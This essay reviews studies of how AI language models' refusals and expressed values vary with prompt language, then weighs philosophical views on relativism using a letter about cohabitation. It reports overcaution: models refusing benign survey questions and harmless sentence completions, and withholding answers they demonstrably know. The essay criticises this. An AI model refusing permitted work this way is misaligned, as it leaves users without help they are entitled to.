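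They sorted the questions by how likely safety training was to target them. The 47 benign questions included one on the importance of family, while the 29 sensitive ones covered topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. An automated judge identified the refusals, but human annotators checked a sample of 500 and found that 27% contained an answer. After correction for this error, the gap between sensitive and benign questions, averaged over all 26 models, fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

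Refusals also rose during training. One version of OLMo refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after the first stage of post-training, 18.6% after the second and 35.7% after the third. The answers it did give became no less accurate. But the model had failed to answer 20.5% of these questions before any of those stages, when it could only continue text, so some failures to answer are evidently not learned refusals.

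The researchers also wanted to know whether a model that refuses lacks the answer. They scored answers with this formula:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − national survey average| ÷ length of the scale

A score of 1 means the model matched the average exactly. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues calculated the answer implied by the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers just as it began to write. On sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718, while the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models that had been through later training. The researchers conclude that safety training often stops a model from expressing its knowledge of a culture, without erasing that knowledge.

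The difference is small. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average error in matching the national average is about 2.5 points instead of 2.8. When the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average accuracy disappeared, although the withheld answers still matched the spread of human answers better. The withheld answers also depended only weakly on which country the prompt named, so a model may have learned roughly what people in the region think but little about Algerians or Jordanians in particular.

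Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that refusals express absorbed norms. A model that had absorbed a strict view of homosexuality could give the low number that most respondents in the region gave. Instead, the models refused questions on homosexuality and related topics 42% of the time, more often than on any other topic, and were fairly accurate when they did answer. They readily answered questions on gender equality but were often wrong. Changing what a model refuses would not correct those answers, which probably requires better training text.

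Safety training can carry moral norms of its own, since someone has to decide which topics are risky. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, had the widest gap in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions, at 37.6 points. Its developers may have copied the caution of English safety data, or they may have wanted the model to avoid these subjects for local reasons. Either reason would produce the same refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than benign ones and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive ones, so safety training doesn't inevitably produce a wide gap.

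### What changes when the questions are in Arabic, Persian or Turkish

Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to the national language (Arabic, Persian or Turkish) made answers less accurate, although absorbed norms should make them more accurate. Accuracy fell by 0.050 on average, or almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. That average seems to give the three languages equal weight, even though Arabic covers 14 of the 16 countries. The loss in Arabic was only 0.016 or 0.033, depending on how the researchers framed the question. The losses in Persian and Turkish were larger, up to 0.092.

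A weaker grasp of Persian or missing cultural knowledge could explain the drop, and the researchers do not claim to separate the two. The models may have learned something about Iranian values from Persian text but been unable to express it well in Persian. Either way, someone who writes in Persian gets the less accurate answer.

The effect of language on refusals depended on how the prompt was framed. Some prompts told the model to imagine being an Egyptian, for example, while others asked how an average Egyptian would respond. The researchers report that switching to the national language made models refuse less when they were told to imagine being someone of that nationality, and more when they were asked about an average person. They take this as a sign that safety training happened mostly in English and left the models poor at recognizing what is risky in other languages.

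The paper's figures for the 29 sensitive questions support only half of that claim. Refusals fell from 24.1% to 16.2% when the model had to imagine being a national, but they also fell slightly, from 17.6% to 16.4%, when it had to describe an average national. If refusals did rise under the second framing, the rise must have come from the less sensitive questions. Absorbed norms still don't easily explain the uneven effect. An Egyptian norm against discussing homosexuality would presumably apply under both framings, and it should produce more refusals in Arabic, not fewer.

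The researchers also compared the answers that models gave for different Arab countries. In English, a model gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 46.5% of the questions. In Arabic the figure was 66.5%, and countries as far apart as Iraq and Sudan received nearly identical answers. People in these countries disagree much more than that, as Moroccans and Egyptians do about divorce. So a model prompted in Arabic loses some of the distinctions it makes in English, even when the prompt names the country. The norms behind its Arabic answers are not those of any one society. They may be a rough average, or they may lean towards the countries that publish the most.

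### How much of the difference is noise?

Researchers who find that a model's answer changes with the language need to know how much it would have changed anyway. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this for 12 models and the ten survey questions that place countries on the cultural map. They asked each question in 30 wordings, which varied in tone and in small details such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question they then calculated

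noise-to-signal ratio = (*s* + *w*) ÷ *c*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers when only chance varies, *w* is the standard deviation across wordings, and *c* is the standard deviation of the average answers of the different models. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own wobble is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 cases where it could be calculated. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38. Changing only the tone moved one model, Mistral, by 2.4 units on the cultural map, a shift comparable to the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of the 29 other wordings, though mostly by one or two points on the ten-point scale.

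When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language of their survey questions, the same Claude model's answers moved by about a tenth of the scale on average. Rewording a question in English can move them about as much, at least on homosexuality. A study that uses a single wording in each language can therefore easily confuse the effect of wording with the effect of language.

The 42% figure depends on how strictly one counts. If the two sources of noise, *s* and *w*, are 0.6 and 0.8, and *c* is 1.2, adding the noise gives 1.4 and the ratio is 1.17, so the case fails. But independent sources partly cancel out, and the usual way to combine them (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 1.0 and a ratio of 0.83, so the case passes. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the stricter method. The ratio also compares noise with differences between models, not between languages, so a model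 can get a bad score merely because all the models agree.

All the prompts were in English, so the study did not directly measure the effects of translation. Translation can only add to the uncertainty. Back-translation or a second translator would catch many errors like the one in the Malay prompt about handwriting, but few of the refusal studies report using either.

Refusals also make it harder to test whether models absorb norms. Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, refused the one on national pride. Societies differ most on questions like these, so safety training removes some of the most useful evidence. The three Chinese Qwen models did answer, and their answers put them on the same self-expression side of the map as the Western models. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as a reason to doubt that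 training text alone determines a model's values. But they did not test Qwen in Chinese, and it might have answered differently.

### Which explanation fits which finding

The table matches the main findings on refusals and expressed values with the explanation that fits each best.

| Finding | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 refused harmless sentences in English but not in Swahili | Uneven safety training | Finishing the sentences offends nobody's morals |
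| False refusals varied by model and nearly vanished after training in many languages | Uneven safety training | The training changed the models, not the speakers' norms |
| Models refused survey questions on homosexuality more than other topics | Safety training | Refusals of sensitive questions rose from one training stage to the next |
| Answers about China's government were more favourable in Chinese | Government-shaped text, at least in part | Scripted news had the strongest effect in the experiment |
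| Survey answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude shifted with the language, but not towards its speakers | Noise or translation | Random variation would look much the same |
| Models scored premarital sex and homosexuality lower in Arabic | Absorbed norms or government-shaped text | The direction fits, but the test was small |
| DeepSeek declined the apology letter far more often in English than in Chinese | Undecided | Absorbed norms and uneven safety training both fit |
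| DeepSeek refused censored topics about equally often in English and Chinese | None of the four | Chinese law applies to the company in every language |

DeepSeek's gap between English and Chinese on the apology letter is too large to be due to chance, and a translation error is unlikely to have turned nearly every refusal into a letter. One test would be to give DeepSeek more safety training in Chinese without adding new Chinese text about relationships. If it then refused to write the letter as often as it does in English, a lack of safety training in Chinese would be the more likely cause of the gap.

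Anthropic found that Claude is warmer in Hindi and Arabic but doesn't know why, so the table leaves this finding out. The warmth in Hindi could come from the manners of Hindi writers or from the people who rated Hindi answers during training.

Absorbed norms explain less of the difference between languages than one might expect, given how much text models are trained on. The best evidence that they contribute is the Arabic scores from the March 2026 test. To confirm this, researchers would have to repeat the test with several translations and compare the scores with surveys from individual Arab countries. To distinguish the norms of Arabic speakers from those that Arab governments allow into print, they would also need to learn what people there think but do not publish, for example through anonymous questionnaires.

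## Can the prompt language tell a model whose norms apply?

Even if a developer knew exactly what every community thinks about unmarried couples living together, a language-tracking policy would still depend on the language identifying the user's community and on the user sharing that community's norm. It would fail a Nigerian who writes in English and gets American norms, and an Indonesian who writes in Indonesian but disagrees with most other Indonesians.

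### Who writes in which language

The first step is least reliable for English. In India's 2011 census, about 129 million people, roughly a tenth of the population, reported speaking English, but only about 260,000 gave it as their mother tongue. English is also Nigeria's official language, so a Nigerian and an Australian can send identical requests even though attitudes to homosexuality differ widely between their countries.

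Chatbots may widen the mismatch, because many people use English with them only for lack of a better option. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) compared the languages of 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, held by 54,841 people between April and September 2024, with the languages people speak in each country. English was strongly over-represented in Asia and Africa, particularly where models handled the local languages badly. The data come from one product and are more than two years old, and the pattern may have weakened as models improved. If refusals followed the prompt language, someone who switched from Yoruba to English to get a competent answer would get a different set of refusals, even though their moral views had not changed.

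In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) objected early on that many people need English for work but would rather convey their own cultural values than American ones. They also noted that Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish are each spoken in countries with different values.

Arabic and Spanish are each an official language in about twenty countries. Countries that share a language can disagree widely, as Mexico and Spain do about abortion, and any norm pooled from them depends on whom the pollsters reached. Wedgwood and colleagues compared models with the speakers of a language, using weighted answers from people the World Values Survey (WVS) had interviewed in that language. Canada was the only French-speaking country in their comparison. A refusal policy built on the same data might apply Quebec's opinions to a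 user in Marseille or Dakar.

Some languages indicate a user's country much more reliably. A request in Indonesian probably comes from Indonesia, where 97% of people in the older Pew survey disapproved of sex between unmarried adults. If language-tracking works anywhere, it should work here. Even so, the other 3% would be about six million of Indonesia's roughly 200 million adults.

In less united societies, a person's country tells you much less about their views. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the survey answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with those of ten models, which they prompted only in English. They scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, then tried to predict the scores from the person's country, from 15 other traits such as age, education, income and religion, or from both. Country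 alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as the 15 other traits combined or more. Country and the other traits together explained at most 43%.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how well country predicts values, because they measure how close people are to a model's answers, and two people can be equally far from a model while disagreeing with each other. The study does show that a national average can mislead. Swedes were closer to the models than the people of any other country, while Muslims were further from them than any other group. A Swedish Muslim who writes in Swedish belongs to both groups, but a model could infer only the nationality from the language.

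The same goes for a gay man in Jakarta, who writes the same Indonesian as the large majority who condemn homosexuality. Translators and learners have even weaker ties to the community. A translator may need the letter for a novel, and a student may need it for homework, so a model can infer little from the request about how either of them lives.

### Who asks for help with the letter

A correct guess about the community can still mislead, because the people who ask for something are not a random sample of it. The numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose that 80% of a language's speakers disapprove of cohabitation and 20% approve, and that those who approve are ten times as likely to ask for help with a letter about moving in. The share of the people asking who approve is then

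(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) = 2 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 71%

A refusal based on the majority norm would mostly affect people who reject that norm. The other 29% also asked for the letter, so they evidently want it despite their disapproval.

More generally, let *a* be the share of speakers who approve, and let *k* be how many times as likely they are to ask as those who disapprove. Then

share of those asking who approve = *ak* ÷ (*ak* + 1 − *a*)

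This is more than half whenever *k* is greater than (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*. The table gives the share for several values.

| Speakers who approve | Twice as likely to ask | 10 times as likely | 50 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 24% | 61% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 93% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% | 97% |

The conclusion fails when few people approve or when approval has little effect on who asks. If 20% approve, they must be more than four times as likely to ask as those who don't for the conclusion to hold. If 3% approve, as in Indonesia, they must be more than 32 times as likely.

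Nobody seems to have measured *k* for requests like this one. It is probably large for the letter, since the user has already decided to move in and most people who strongly disapprove of cohabitation don't do that. But people sometimes do things they believe are wrong, and someone who is ashamed of the move may need more help with the letter than someone who isn't. For other requests, *k* could be close to 1 or even below it. For example, the people who ask whether it is a sin to live together before marriage may well be mostly devout.

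Chatbot users also differ from the general population. Daepp and Slaughter cite several studies in which younger and better-educated people were more likely to have taken up AI, and younger people are often more permissive about sex. If 35% of chatbot users approved instead of 20%, those who approve would need to be only about twice as likely to ask as everyone else to make up most of those asking.

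Someone who thinks refusals should follow the norms of the prompt's language could reply that a community's norm binds its dissenters too. That may be true, but refusing for that reason imposes the community's values on the user, so the refusal can no longer be defended as respect for the user's own values.

### A stated country compared with a language

If language is a poor clue, a model might do better when users say where they are from. Jeripity Venkata compared the two clues in April 2026, using the ten personal dilemmas described earlier. The prompts were in English or a main language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Across ten countries, three models gave 840 answers and refused none of the requests. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly favouring family and community) to 5 (strongly favouring individual choice).

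| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country | 3.94 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |

In all three models, stating the country changed the advice more than switching language did. Once the prompt named the country, the language made almost no difference on average, although the local language caused small shifts in opposite directions in Claude and Gemini. A developer who relied on language to convey a user's values would get opposite results from these two models.

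Nigeria is the clearest example of how the prompt language can fail to identify a user's country. The audit used English as Nigeria's language, so a Nigerian's prompt that did not mention the country was identical to an American's. The advice scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States. When the prompt named Nigeria, the score fell to 3.78.

The scoring is a weak point because the judge models knew which country each user came from and may have read the same advice differently for a Nigerian than for an American. The identical English prompts received close scores, which suggests that this bias was small, at least for Nigeria. But the two judges agreed only moderately, and the audit used only ten dilemmas, which Jeripity Venkata translated with Google Translate. There were no refusals, so the audit is only indirect evidence about when a model would decline to help.

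Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with the WVS. In nine countries, the advice was more individualist than the survey suggests. In Japan it was less individualist, by 0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded. If that is right, stating a country can make a model respond to a caricature of it. However, the Japanese result is doubtful because some of the survey items appear to be mislabelled. The audit uses three of them to measure attitudes to authority, gender roles and divorce, but Wedgwood and colleagues, who worked with the same survey, file two of these under trust in institutions and the third under traditional authority. The comparison of language with stated country is not affected, because it does not use the survey.

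In their July 2026 study, Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar advantage when users named their country. In one condition, the user wrote in the local language and added a sentence like "I am from Egypt". Adding the sentence raised the net share of movement towards people's real answers from −4% to 4% for GPT-5.4, from −10% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 9% to 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from −27% to −4% for Qwen3. The sentence helped every model, but most of the movement still did not bring the answers closer to those of people in the user's country.

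All four models also gave fewer usable answers when the user named a country. Gemini's rate fell from 85% to 80%, largely because of refusals, which were most common in Arabic. Someone who mentions their country in the hope of a more suitable answer may therefore get no answer.

A larger experiment suggests that language adds little once the prompt specifies the country. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The instruction brought the answers closer to those of the country's people than prompting in their language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English. Neither method overcame the models' general lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

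If a language carried special information about its own society, a model should judge Turkish norms best in Turkish and German norms best in German. In a September 2026 study, Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate everyday norms in Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey. They asked about each country in English and in all four countries' languages. In the table, a score of 1 means that a model's estimates fully captured the measured differences between the countries, and 0 means that they captured none.

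| Model | English for all four countries | Each country's own language | Best single language for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 (English) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.39 (German) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 (English or Portuguese) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 (Portuguese) |

Gemini predicted norms as well when asked about all four countries in Portuguese as when asked about each in its own language. The last column looks slightly better than it should because the best of five languages was picked afterwards. But the differences between the first two columns are also small, about one standard error or less. In a wider comparison of 16 societies, using the local language instead of English reduced the models' average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. The models were predicting the norms of a country named in the prompt,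 which is easier than inferring the country from the language.

### The case for using language anyway

The best argument for using language as a signal is that it is always available. A user who reveals nothing else has still chosen a language, and they don't have to tell a company their religion, their location or whom they live with. This matters most to people for whom disclosure is risky, such as an unmarried couple in a country that punishes cohabitation, because a policy that depends on disclosure will serve them badly.

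There is also evidence that models know more about a culture in its own language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested roughly 80 models in 13 languages other than English. A model might do worse on questions about Greek culture in Greek simply because its Greek is poor. To allow for this, the researchers also used general questions that require no local knowledge, and calculated

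local advantage = (*L*₁ − *E*₁) − (*L*₂ − *E*₂)

where *L* and *E* are a model's estimated ability in the local language and in English, on questions about the culture (1) and on general questions (2). In Chinese, the models did better than in English on questions about China, by 0.48 on the study's scale, but worse on general questions, by 0.44. The local advantage was therefore 0.92. It was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that the study reports. Every question about a culture named the country in both versions, so the language contributed something that the country's name did not.

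For most of the 13 languages, though, this advantage at most offset the models' weaker command of the language, and questions in English worked as well or better. *CulturALL* (2026) reports a clearer benefit on tasks set in particular cultures. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower with English translations than with the original prompts, which the paper attributes to translation losing some of the cultural context.

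Both studies used questions with correct answers, but knowing facts about a culture is different from knowing which norms a user accepts. A model that knows how Indonesian families break awkward news can write a better letter in Indonesian, but that knowledge gives it no reason to refuse to write one.

Language also often fails to bring out a model's local knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call language an "often noisy proxy" for culture. They give the example of GPT-4o, which answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They then tested seven older models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. An English prompt that said where the user lived usually beat a local-language prompt that named no country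 by more than 10 percentage points, and in one case by 68.

They also found that a user need not name a country. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, closed much of the gap. Ordinary requests often contain such words. An Indonesian who mentions the rent in rupiah gives a model a better clue to the country than English grammar could, without saying anything about religion or morals.

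Better clues to a user's country do not solve the problem of users who differ from their compatriots, and can make it worse. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for short stories, naming a country made the stories more alike and, according to the model that judged them, more stereotyped. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten mostly older models answer WVS questions on behalf of ten countries. On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the majority's answer, but their answers varied less than those of the country's real inhabitants. Their answers on ethical values and norms varied more than the inhabitants' did, so models do not always exaggerate agreement.

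A wrong guess matters more when it leads the model to refuse than when it only affects the wording. The user can fix too formal a greeting to the parents by changing one word. But if the model assumes the user should not be moving in at all, the user gets no letter and probably no hint that the language they wrote in was the reason.

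## Does moral disagreement between cultures justify different refusals?

Suppose a model could reliably tell which community a user belongs to. A defender of the language-tracking policy would still have to show that the community's norms are the right ones to apply. The usual argument starts from moral disagreement:

1. Communities differ in their moral norms.
2. No community's norms are privileged, meaning that none has a better claim than the others to be correct.
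3. So a model should apply the norms of the community it addresses.

The surveys support step 1 for premarital sex, but hardly for murder. Some of the disagreement may be factual rather than moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that people who share a value can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the facts. Two sets of parents may both want their daughter to be happy, but one set objects to the move because they expect the boyfriend to leave her. Evidence about how such couples fare could in principle settle their disagreement.

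Step 2 has some popular appeal. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which people were more willing to say that both sides of a moral dispute could be right when the two sides came from very different cultures. They were also more willing to say this about abortion than about robbery.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. If no norms are privileged, the norms of the user's community aren't either. A developer could accept both premises and still apply its own norms everywhere, help everybody, or decide at random. The argument needs a further premise, that when no norms are privileged, a developer should follow those of the user's community. That premise is itself a moral norm, and steps 1 and 2 don't support it.

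Step 2 is also ambiguous. It could mean that each community's norms are true for that community, that there are several reasonable ways to rank the same values, or just that nobody knows which norms are correct.

### What relativists hold

On the first reading, step 2 is a form of moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a moral framework, such as a society's. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended it in a 1975 essay, available in Spanish as Harman (2015), *Una defensa del relativismo moral*. He compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Harman argues that, in the same way, an act can be wrong only in relation to an agreement. People have an agreement in his sense, even without a contract or ceremony, when each of them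 intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same.

Harman limits this claim to what he calls inner judgements, which are judgements that somebody ought or ought not to do something. He gives them the form

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

where *A* is a person, *D* an act, *C* the relevant considerations and *M* the attitudes that motivate the person, which Harman takes to be intentions to keep an agreement. The formula means roughly that, given *C* and *M*, the best reasons favour *A*'s doing *D*. Harman imagines a contented employee of a murder business who grew up to despise everyone outside the "family". Our moral considerations carry no weight with this man, so Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill his next victim. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

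The theory explains why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help, which is otherwise puzzling. Harman suggests that one would expect this view to come from a bargain between unequal parties. Rich and poor alike gain from a rule against harming people, but the burden of a strong duty to help would fall mostly on the rich, so they agree only to a weaker one.

Harman's view gives the language-tracking policy less support than one might expect in the case of the letter about moving in. On his view, a person is party to an agreement only as far as she intends to keep it. A user who is about to move in with her partner may well not intend to keep the part about waiting for marriage, though she might if she thinks of the move as a lapse. A developer that sees nothing wrong with cohabitation but has its model tell her to wait would be invoking a morality it doesn't hold.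 Harman's example is someone who says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek but plans to hit back himself. Harman does not count that statement as a full moral judgement by the speaker.

An opinion poll also isn't enough to establish what a society's moral agreement is. Harman describes a society in which everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, although other principles they hold imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that the slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. Relative to their own agreement, the owners ought to free the slaves, but a survey would find unanimous support for slavery. A developer who wanted to apply the norms of Indonesian speakers would likewise have to work out what their commitments to honesty and family loyalty imply about a truthful letter to one's parents, a question that the polls on sex between unmarried adults did not cover.

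Harman's student David Wong defends a more restrained relativism in *Natural Moralities*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it rather different from what usually goes by that name. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Wong compares moralities to bridges. People build moralities mainly to make cooperation possible, and that purpose and the available materials allow more than one design, but not every design. Every adequate morality has to include reciprocity, and its defenders must be able to justify it to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods, such as the claim that women are naturally incapable. A rule that daughters must wait for marriage because women can't judge men's characters would fail this test, but a rule that sons and daughters should both wait because a marriage joins two families might pass.

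Wong also denies that belonging to a group is enough to make a person subject to its norms. He grew up in a Chinese American family in Minneapolis. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, he recalls that his European American friends also had duties to their families but that these weighed less on them, though he and his friends presumably spoke English to one another.

### Relative to whom?

A relativist developer still has to decide whose standards count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent relativism, which judges an act by the standards of the person who does it, from the more common appraiser relativism, which uses the standards of whoever is judging. The letter involves two acts. The user moves in with a partner, and the developer, through its model, helps announce the move or declines to. A refusal policy is about the second act. The developer performs that act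 and, when it writes the policy, also judges it, so both kinds of relativism point to the developer's own standards, which would normally be the same in every language.

If the model, rather than the developer, is the appraiser, and its standards are whatever its training happened to leave it with in each language, then no refusal could be a mistake, not even GPT-5.2's refusals to finish harmless English sentences.

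The views of the people affected by the letter are no easier to follow. The user's parents may condemn the move, but it also affects the partner and the partner's parents, who may be delighted.

Agent relativism does tell us to judge the move itself by the standards of the person moving, who is the user. If these are the user's personal standards, there is probably nothing to object to. If they are the community's, someone has to decide which community. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person whose religion and nationality support opposite views of abortion, and notes that there is no objective way to determine which groups matter. It also raises the question of whether a dissident who challenges a society's basic standards is necessarily wrong. A user who moves in against the wishes of everyone they know is a dissident on a small scale, and a developer that followed the majority would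 have to treat them as mistaken without hearing their reasons.

### Does relativism require tolerance?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that relativism doesn't oblige people to leave other societies alone, though many like it because they think it does. Williams (1972), in *Interlude: Relativism*, calls this popular version "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". Its supporters say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another's values. But the "wrong" in that conclusion isn't relative to any society, so it contradicts their starting point. The "should" in step 3 has the same problem if step 2 is relativism. A developer could reply that applying the audience's norms isn't right for the developer's own society, and a consistent relativist would have no answer.

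Williams accepts that someone with wider experience may rightly come to see a reaction to a foreign custom as parochial. But he describes "when in Rome do as the Romans do" as at best a principle of etiquette. That seems about right for the greeting in the letter. His example of something more than etiquette is the horror that Cortés's soldiers felt at the Aztecs' sacrificial temples. He thinks it would be absurd to call this horror merely parochial, since it showed that the soldiers regarded the victims as human beings.

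He also doubts that it is clear what "a society" is. For example, he says some Welsh nationalists talk about the survival of Welsh as though forgetting the language would kill people. Talk about the norms of Indonesian speakers similarly confuses two meanings of a community. If the community is the people who share certain values, its members disapprove of cohabitation by definition, but the user may not be a member. If it is everyone who speaks Indonesian, the user is a member, but not all members share the norm.

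Relativists have two replies. Harman complains that critics like Williams pick an inconsistent definition of relativism and then refute it. His own version avoids the inconsistency, but only because it implies nothing about whether to interfere. Wong tries to restore the link between relativism and tolerance by adding a moral principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. A universalist can accept this too, but it rules out more interference if relativism is true, because more people would then reject any justification we could offer, even if they knew all the facts. Some societies may not accept the principle itself, so the argument does not prove that everyone must be tolerant.

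The principle also seems unlikely to help someone defending refusals. Declining to write a letter is not usually interference, because the user can write it without help. If it does count as interference, the developer owes the user a justification, and the disapproval of most people who speak the user's language does not justify the refusal to a user who does not share the norm.

The user is writing this letter to tell their parents about the move, which weakens the objection that the company interferes with the parents by helping their child defy them. The objection would be stronger if the user had asked for help hiding the move.

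### Several reasonable rankings

Value pluralism holds that several genuine values can conflict and that no single ranking of them is correct. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, insisted that it was not relativism. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) mocks the idea that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. He thinks that human values are objective and limited in number ("74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that someone with enough imagination can see why a person would live by any of them, even one they would never choose themselves.

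The quarrel about moving in fits Berlin's view well. The parents put family loyalty first, their child puts freedom first, and each can understand why the other's value matters. If Berlin is right, neither need be mistaken. A developer that agreed with him would have no good reason to refuse the letter on the ground that the move is wrong, or to add a paragraph calling the parents old-fashioned.

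However, pluralism gives no reason to assign a single ranking of values to each language. Berlin says that ideals vary with temperament as well as culture, so two sisters in Jakarta can reasonably disagree about whether to wait until marriage to have sex. If both rankings are reasonable, the user's ranking doesn't become less reasonable because the neighbours prefer the other.

Pluralism still rules some conduct out. Berlin says that Nazi values have to be fought, by war if necessary. His grounds are less clear, because he also says he can understand how someone might come to hold those values. His main complaint is that the Nazis were wrong about the facts, for example in believing that some people are subhuman. That objection would also apply to many norms that rest on false beliefs about women or minorities, but not to a cruel norm whose supporters were right about the facts. Berlin would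 presumably want to rule that out too.

Critics of pluralism ask why, if loyalty and freedom are both objectively good, one can't be objectively better in a particular case, even if it is hard to tell which. Berlin found this implausible for pairs such as justice and mercy. If the critics are right, either the parents or their child is mistaken after all.

### The universalist case

Universalists believe that at least some moral standards hold for everybody. Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, develops a version of this view from Aristotle. She starts with parts of life that nobody can avoid, such as the fear of death, bodily appetites, the sharing of limited resources and the company of other people. Everyone handles these well or badly, so she treats different traditions as rival answers to the same questions. Some answers are plainly bad, such as the law in the Greek city of Cyme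 that made a murder defendant automatically guilty if the prosecutor could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Nussbaum expects comparison and criticism to eliminate many bad answers but often to leave more than one acceptable answer.

A universalist can give different people different advice. Nussbaum compares a moral decision to a navigator's. The right course depends on the weather, but it isn't right only from a local point of view. Harman, a relativist, makes much the same point in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). Drivers keep left in England and right in France, but both may be following a single demand, to follow local law and custom about where to drive. Relativism about what people ought to do is true only if two people are subject to different moral demands and the difference can't be explained by their circumstances together with a more basic demand that applies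 to both.

Most changes a considerate writer would make between Jakarta and Rotterdam do not meet that condition. The form of address, the warning about the criminal code and the extra tact for an anxious mother all follow from duties to be polite, honest and careful that apply in both cities. A developer can therefore vary the letter considerably without accepting step 2.

Nussbaum's approach is probably least secure on sexual conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's responses to bodily appetites have ranged from asceticism to hedonism, and it is not obvious that human nature favours any one of them. Nussbaum herself sees the influence of culture on the experiences she starts from as a serious threat to her approach. She cites Michel Foucault's work on the ancient Greeks, who worried about self-mastery but not much about whether a man's partner was male or female,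 so they were not having today's argument about homosexuality. Cohabitation may be a similar case. Living together unmarried may not be quite the same act where marriage is an alliance between two families as it is where marriage is a private decision.

Michele Moody-Adams, another defender of moral objectivity, questions relativists' idea of a culture. According to its description on AbeBooks, her book *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) argues that cultures are mixtures full of borrowings and contradictions, not sealed off from one another. The Indonesians who challenged the cohabitation law in court are part of Indonesian culture too. A developer that refused the letter in Indonesian out of deference to "Indonesian norms" would be taking one side in an argument among Indonesians.

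The obvious reply is that universalists have often been confident and wrong. Most Europeans of the colonial period assumed that their morals were superior to everyone else's, and relativism became respectable in the twentieth century largely because anthropologists rejected this assumption. Williams concedes that many people interfered with other societies when they should not have, without understanding them, and often more brutally than the practices they were trying to stop. This history is a good reason to distrust a company's confidence in its own norms, but a weak reason to trust a local majority's norms instead, since majorities have a poor record as well. People who condemn colonialism also seldom mean that it was wrong only by their own society's standards.

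### Whether doubt favours refusing or helping

A developer might conclude that it doesn't know whether the parents or their child is right. Disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, as it would be if two friends added up the same restaurant bill and got different totals. That evidence is stronger when people reached their views independently, so a million people's agreement on a rule counts for less if they all learned it from the same preacher.

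This kind of doubt does not by itself favour refusing. Let *q* be the probability that moving in would be wrong. Let *h* be how bad it would be to have helped if it is wrong, and *r* how bad it would be to have refused if it isn't. Helping is the better choice when

*q* × *h* < (1 − *q*) × *r*

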